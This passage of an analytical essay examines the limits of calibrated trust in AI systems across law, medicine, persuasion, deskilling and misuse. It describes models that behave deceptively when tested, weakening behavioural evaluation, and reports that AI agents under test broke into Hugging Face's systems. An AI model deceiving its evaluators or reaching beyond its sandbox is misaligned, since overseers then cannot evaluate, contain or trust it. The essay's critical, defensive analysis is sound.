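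A person who knows both the subject and the language has to read the statement and its definitions to rule this out. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, since a theorem's statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands. She also has to compare the formal statement with the prose, because a manuscript can describe a more general result than the one Lean checked. Lean does not assess whether the theorem is new or interesting.

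With a formal proof, users have to trust only a few lines, which an expert can examine. No display of confidence reduces the need for trust that much. But the method requires a statement in formal language, and nobody knows how to write "this mark is harmless" so that a program could derive it from axioms.

Legal work also has some mechanical checks, but they settle much less. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes the current rules for lawyers who use AI. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that how much they should check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. A New York policy that took effect in June 2026 includes a model rule that judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes. Their signature certifies the review, and courts may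 punish those who skipped it. A database of such failures lists more than 2,293 incidents.

A lawyer can quickly spot an invented case, because legal databases show whether it exists. A false description of a real case takes longer to catch, because she has to read the decision. At ten minutes each, checking a document's 30 citations takes five hours. She can't stop after the first ten prove correct, because the eleventh may still be wrong. Unlike the steps of a Lean proof, which software checks, each citation needs a human reader.

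Williams calls invented and misdescribed cases errors of commission. An error of omission, such as leaving out a decision the court is bound to follow, is harder to find because nothing in the document points to it. He argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal such an error even in principle, and that the only way to find it is to redo the research. This is slightly too strong, because a lawyer who already knows the missing case may sometimes notice the gap, but it holds for everyone else. New York City's bar association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own, which would catch some omissions but use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

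Lawyers could check less if they knew where a tool fails. The American Bar Association allows less checking when earlier testing gives lawyers a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. Williams finds that the evidence they would need does not exist for legal AI. Studies report how often particular tools made errors at one point in time, but not how serious the errors were or how likely a reviewer was to notice them. Their methods also differ too much for their results to be compared. Legal institutions have responded with training, checklists and duties to review, which encourage care but don't show lawyers where a tool is likely to fail.

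Where a judge adopts New York's rule, it also applies to people without lawyers. A tenant who uses an assistant to contest a clause in her lease can learn to look up each case it cites, and perhaps to read the decisions, but she has no practical way to discover that it left out the ruling that decides her dispute.

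## What calibrated trust cannot protect against

If an AI assistant leaves the ruling that decides a tenant's dispute out of her court filing, she can lose her case even after checking everything she could. She, not the company that built the assistant, has to answer to the court for the filing because she signed it. Asking users to trust AI systems to the right degree could make failures like this look like the users' own mistakes.

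### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage of them. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly blame someone who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains the comparison in its notice of a session with her. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, by accident or by design, and this protects the technology.

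Suppose a clinic asks a nurse to approve 400 AI-written replies to patients in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If 1 percent of the replies are dangerously wrong, she gets four of them each shift, and they look like the other 396. When a wrong reply harms a patient, the clinic's records show that she approved it. Her managers can say that she trusted the system too much, although they chose the system, set the pace and never gave her its test results.

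In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide their trust between an expert and the AI system that supports the expert. Their 157 participants played students who planned a term's courses with a simulated academic advisor. The advisor worked alone, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an AI assistant that monitored the conversation automatically. In three of the six versions, the advisor at first missed an invalid course, but every student ended up with a correct schedule.

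The advisor's errors lowered people's trust in the advisor and their willingness to come back. But seeing the AI assistant correct an error did not make people trust the assistant more, and the kind of AI involvement did not significantly affect how they divided their trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that people may continue to hold the human expert responsible even when an AI system visibly shapes the outcome.

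This supports Elish's idea less than it may seem. The advisor had made the mistake, so it was reasonable to trust them less. None of the six versions had the AI system make an error that the advisor then passed on, which would be closer to the nurse's position. With about 26 people per version, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

Calibrated trust would still be good for the nurse, since she would be better off knowing how often the system is wrong and on which questions. But the objection shows that she can't be expected to work this out by herself, and that her managers could use her failure to do so as an excuse.

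### Trusting through other people

The best reply to the objection is that trust in AI systems could work like trust in medicines, with other people doing most of the judging. People seldom judge a new medicine themselves, but rely on the researchers who tested it, the regulator that approved it and the pharmacist who can lose a licence for dispensing the wrong one.

Gabriel and colleagues distinguished trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment with the user. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, apply both to the developer as well, so the woman who photographed the mark on her forearm has four questions to ask:

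| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can it assess a photograph like mine? | Does it serve my interests? |
| Developer | Can the company build and test such a system? | Does the company want what is good for me, or something else? |

A user's own experience may show her that an assistant is competent without showing her whose interests it serves. Manzini and colleagues imagine someone who thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, when its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. Every booking might go smoothly, so her trust in its competence would be well founded, but she could use it for years without finding out that she pays a little more for each trip.

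Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels. Developers should test how people respond to an assistant as well as what it can do. They should also show that their organisation deserves trust, for example by publishing how they assess risks and having a separate internal team test their models. Finally, regulators, auditors and professional bodies should check the developers' claims and give users a way to seek redress. This evidence reduces the need for trust. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's character can still be confident in the hospital because of the rules and professional standards that govern it.

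Calibrated trust can fail when companies mislead their customers, as tobacco companies did about smoking and Volkswagen did about emissions. A company that signs up to a set of principles improves its reputation immediately and often suffers little if it breaks them. Also, when more than one company is behind a product, none of them may end up responsible for it. If a small firm builds a skin-checking app on another company's model, the model's developer may not have foreseen this use, and the small firm may not have access to the model's inner workings.

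Marchal and colleagues describe what outsiders would need from a system to judge it. They ask for demonstrable competence, which could mean that a model has to meet an agreed standard in each field, such as medicine, before it is widely used, with experts supervising the tests. They also want falsifiability, meaning that a system presents its claims in a way that lets others prove them wrong. It would list the evidence and tools it used and state what would change its conclusion. An assistant that called a mole harmless might add that this does not hold if the mole has grown in the past year. The woman, who knows that hers has, could then see that the answer does not apply to her.

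The third property that Marchal and colleagues ask for is epistemic virtue, which includes telling the truth and admitting the limits of one's knowledge. To support these properties, they propose systems that record provenance, meaning where information came from and who authorised it. A system could attach a cryptographic signature to its output, so that anyone could confirm which model produced it and that nobody had altered it since. This would expose a forged test report, but it would not show that an answer is true, because a wrong diagnosis can carry a valid signature. Marchal and colleagues also warn that such records could help governments or companies monitor people.

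These demands could create new work for users. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed explanations take effort to read and that people may ignore them. The evidence is more useful to an auditor with a week to examine it than to a patient with five minutes.

Parts of such a system exist, but it is far from complete. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard a system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output automatically. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the nurse could not yet appeal to them. Even when they apply, she will not be able to tell which four replies are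 wrong just by being aware of automation bias.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators might see things that published test results leave out. But the commitments are voluntary, and users will benefit only if the evaluators can report what they find.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to treating trust as something that audits and certificates can produce. They argue that this approach favours the perspective of institutions and developers over that of users and communities. An explanation that satisfies a regulator may mean nothing to the person it concerns. People whom institutions have watched or discriminated against may also be right to distrust a system that meets every standard. Amugongo et al. draw on Ubuntu, an African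 philosophy that understands a person through their relationships with others, to propose that developers work with communities over the long term and involve them at every stage.

Involving the people a system affects in planning its tests can improve the evidence about the system as well as their relationship with its developers. Patients who help plan a test of a skin-checking system, for example, might point out that hardly any of the photographs show skin like theirs. But the developers would still have to run the test, because good relations with a community do not establish how often a system is wrong.

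The burden objection therefore holds against one version of the goal, in which developers release a system, publish a warning and leave users to calibrate their trust. It is much weaker if the developer has to show, before release, how often typical users accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Under that requirement, the developer is responsible for the failure if users accept most of the wrong answers.

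### When the system supplies the evidence

Much of what a user learns about an assistant comes from the assistant itself. It gives the answer, the reasons for it, and the replies to her doubts. These can mislead her if the assistant is sycophantic. An assistant could also be so persuasive that her confidence reflects its skill in argument more than the strength of its case.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this skill in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political subject. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude,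 GPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade people by giving them information.

All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had also chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement compared with the control group.

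| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made the systems write about as much as a debater and take as long over it.

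Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the amount of information. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. People seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot.

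At two minutes per claim, checking all 37 would take 74 minutes, while the conversation itself typically lasted 14. Goldman thought laypeople could learn something from seeing which expert has an answer to every objection. This is a poor guide when one side can produce answers faster than anyone can check them.

The effects also extended to how much money people gave, at least for small sums. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

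Most of the change in people's opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of one conversation with an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who talks to an assistant every day might be affected more, but the experiments did not test this.

The study shows that a system can change people's minds about immigration or taxes when its operator wants it to, and that people don't notice its false claims. It did not measure trust in AI systems. A system could plausibly persuade people of its own reliability the same way, but these experiments didn't test that. Ordinary assistants also aren't instructed to win arguments. A more immediate worry is that developers could use research on trust to design assistants that people trust when they shouldn't, as Manzini and colleagues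 warn.

The obvious remedy is evidence from outside the system. If an independent tester has checked the assistant on photographs like hers, the woman need not rely on how convincing it sounds. But she still has to know that the results exist and give them more weight than the conversation she has just had. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems.

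### When good behaviour does not predict good behaviour

An independent test helps only if the system behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test. People assume this about most equipment. A bathroom scale that is accurate for 50 people will probably be accurate for the next one, because its readings don't depend on who is watching. AI systems are less predictable, and developers have reported that their own models behaved deceptively in tests.

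The problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a system is unsafe, in the sense that it would do something harmful in a situation that matters. A safe system passes every test. An unsafe one passes each test with probability $r$. If the system passes $n$ tests in a row, the odds that it is unsafe become

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{passed})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{passed})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times r^{n}$$

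If a system has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe before testing, how far 1,000 passed tests reduce that chance depends on $r$, the share of tests an unsafe system would pass. If $r$ is 99 percent, the chance falls to about 1 in 440,000. If $r$ is 99.99 percent, it falls only to about 4.5 percent, and if $r$ is 100 percent, it doesn't fall at all. The tester sees 1,000 passes in each case and cannot tell from them which value of $r$ applies.

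A high value of $r$ can have an innocent cause. A skin-checking system might fail on photographs taken under yellow street lighting, and the testers may not have included any. They can add some once they think of it. A system that behaves differently during testing is a harder problem, because its behaviour on the added cases would be just as unrepresentative. More testing of the same kind would increase people's confidence without justifying the increase.

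One reply is that auditors need not rely on behaviour alone. Marchal and colleagues describe research that tries to identify which internal computations led a model to its conclusion. It could one day let auditors check how a system weighs its evidence. They say this work is still at an early stage and is not guaranteed to work on the largest models.

By definition, a calibrated user should not be confident when the evidence cannot separate a safe system from an unsafe one, however good the record looks. A defender of calibrated trust could also say that the idea already covers this case for that reason. But the definition gives the user little help, because she cannot estimate $r$, and two years of good results give her every reason to relax. For actions that could do great damage, limiting what the system can do is safer than relying on anyone's estimate of how it will behave.

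### Deferring to a better judge

When sound evidence shows that an AI system is better than its user, calibrated trust means accepting nearly everything the system says. A doctor who does this for several years may lose the ability to notice when the system fails.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each classify skin marks as harmless or suspicious. The doctor is correct 90 percent of the time and the system 99 percent, and they make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 108 times. The system is right in 99 of these cases and the doctor in 9. The doctor should therefore defer to the system if no other opinion is available. But if a colleague can look at the disputed cases, the doctor's judgement is still useful, because the system is wrong in about 1 in 12 of them.

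Now suppose that, after years of deferring, the doctor is right only 70 percent of the time. The doctor and the system disagree in 304 of the 1,000 cases, and the doctor is right in 7 of those. The colleague has to review about 43 disputed cases for each error found. A hospital would probably stop paying for these reviews, although the system makes as many errors as before.

Whether doctors lose skill in this way is an open question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn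 into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648).

If AI caused the whole difference, then in about 60 of every 1,000 unassisted procedures the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and each period lasted only three months. The patients may have differed between the periods, or something else may have changed in the clinics. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skills.

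A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 millimetres or more.

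| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI system, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients. Doctors who use AI for some patients may search less carefully when they work without it, then recover once they no longer use it at all. That would suggest a change in attention more than a loss of skill.

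The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss either. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points. That is close to the 6-point fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI system than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

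A hospital has to weigh any loss against the benefit. If an AI system raises detection by 5 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, patients as a whole gain if it is on in more than about 55 percent of procedures. This calculation leaves out the value of having doctors who can tell when the system has started to fail.

People who are still learning may be harmed more, because they have no existing skill to rely on. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, about 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. People's results with AI help also overstated how well they would do without it. Students or employers who judged skill by those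 results would overestimate it and underestimate the dependence on AI.

The comparison is between people who chose to ask for help and people who did not, and weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The researchers randomly varied the cost of help and used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later improvement, but the two rates above do not include that correction. The experiment was also short and used only one kind of puzzle.

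How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers argue that AI slows learning when it replaces practice and may speed it up when it adds to practice, although the two uses can look the same. They looked for a pattern in practice records that could reveal AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for two major competitions. Among newer users who reached one of the competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better results without AI.

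AI use may still hold back talented programmers. The competitions admit people who have learned to program well, so most of those it had held back would have failed to qualify. The study is observational, so it cannot show what caused anyone's progress. But it does support occasionally testing people without AI, because their assisted work does not show what they have learned.

Losing a skill is not always a harm. Few people can now find their way by the stars, and most people will never need to. Someone who favours relying on accuracy alone could add that a hospital should use whichever judge is more accurate and stop worrying about the other. That is reasonable if somebody else can detect the system's failures and take over when it stops working. The skill is worth protecting when the user is the only check or the only fallback, as a surgeon may be in the middle of an operation.

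Hospitals could protect doctors' skills by scheduling some procedures without AI and comparing each doctor's results over time. Marchal and colleagues suggest that assistants should support a user's reasoning instead of replacing it, for example by asking what she thinks of an essay's structure before offering to write the essay. They acknowledge that users may find attempts to encourage critical thought unhelpful or pedantic. A company that adopted this approach might lose customers to one whose assistant simply wrote the essay. Marchal and colleagues also note that a loss of thinking skills could take years to appear, by which time the systems people use will have changed.

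Calibrated trust does not prevent this loss of skill and can contribute to it, because users with calibrated trust defer to systems that are better at the task than they are. It therefore needs to be paired with a second goal of keeping enough people able to do the task without help.

### Harm that needs nobody's trust

All the problems so far involve someone who relies on a system's output. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face's staff had not asked the agents anything or taken their advice, so no belief about the reliability of OpenAI's models would have protected them.

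Even this can partly be seen as a failure of calibrated trust, because the people who ran the test trusted that the agents could not reach outside systems. Whoever decides what a system may access is relying on the system and the barriers around it, and should know how dependable both are. But the barriers have to hold even if that judgement is wrong. Marchal and colleagues propose keeping agents in closed environments with only the tools they need for the task, and requiring a person's explicit approval for any further access. Such limits reduce the damage without anyone having to predict what an agent will do.

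Other people can also suffer when a user's trust is well placed. Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to reject unreliable applicants, and 95 percent of its rejections are correct. He knows this figure and trusts the system accordingly. A wrong rejection costs him 50, because he soon finds another tenant, and a check costs 20. He should therefore act without checking if the system is more than 60 percent likely to be right, by the rule for deciding when to check an answer. But a wrong rejection costs the applicant 2,000. If he also had to count her loss, the threshold would be about 99 percent, and he would check every rejection. A law that made him pay for her loss would help her, but better information about the system's accuracy would not.

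Many careful users can also do harm together. Marchal and colleagues worry about most people depending on systems with similar training data and aims. If every clinic in a city uses the same skin-checking system, and it misses one rare form of melanoma, a patient who goes to a second clinic will get the same wrong answer. Each clinic may correctly trust the system to be right 99 percent of the time, but patients would be safer if some clinics used a different system, even a slightly less accurate one.

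Misuse is the clearest example of a harm that calibrated trust cannot prevent. A scammer may know exactly how well an AI system writes convincing messages, and his calibrated trust makes him more effective. His victims do not need to trust an AI system, or even know that one is involved. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the machines still persuaded them. Developers can limit misuse by refusing certain requests and watching for abuse, and the police can pursue the people responsible.

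We can sort these cases by asking whether the harm would still have happened if the user had known exactly how likely each answer was to be right. With that knowledge, the woman with the mark on her forearm would have gone to a dermatologist. The nurse would have stopped the four dangerous replies, if her managers had let her spend longer on them. In such cases calibrated trust is the right aim, although developers and auditors have to supply most of the evidence. But the landlord would still have rejected the applicant, and the scammer would have carried on. The knowledge also would not have settled the kind of decision that Benk and Sokol describe, in which no answer is simply right. The agents would still have broken into Hugging Face, because the break-in did not depend on anyone believing them.
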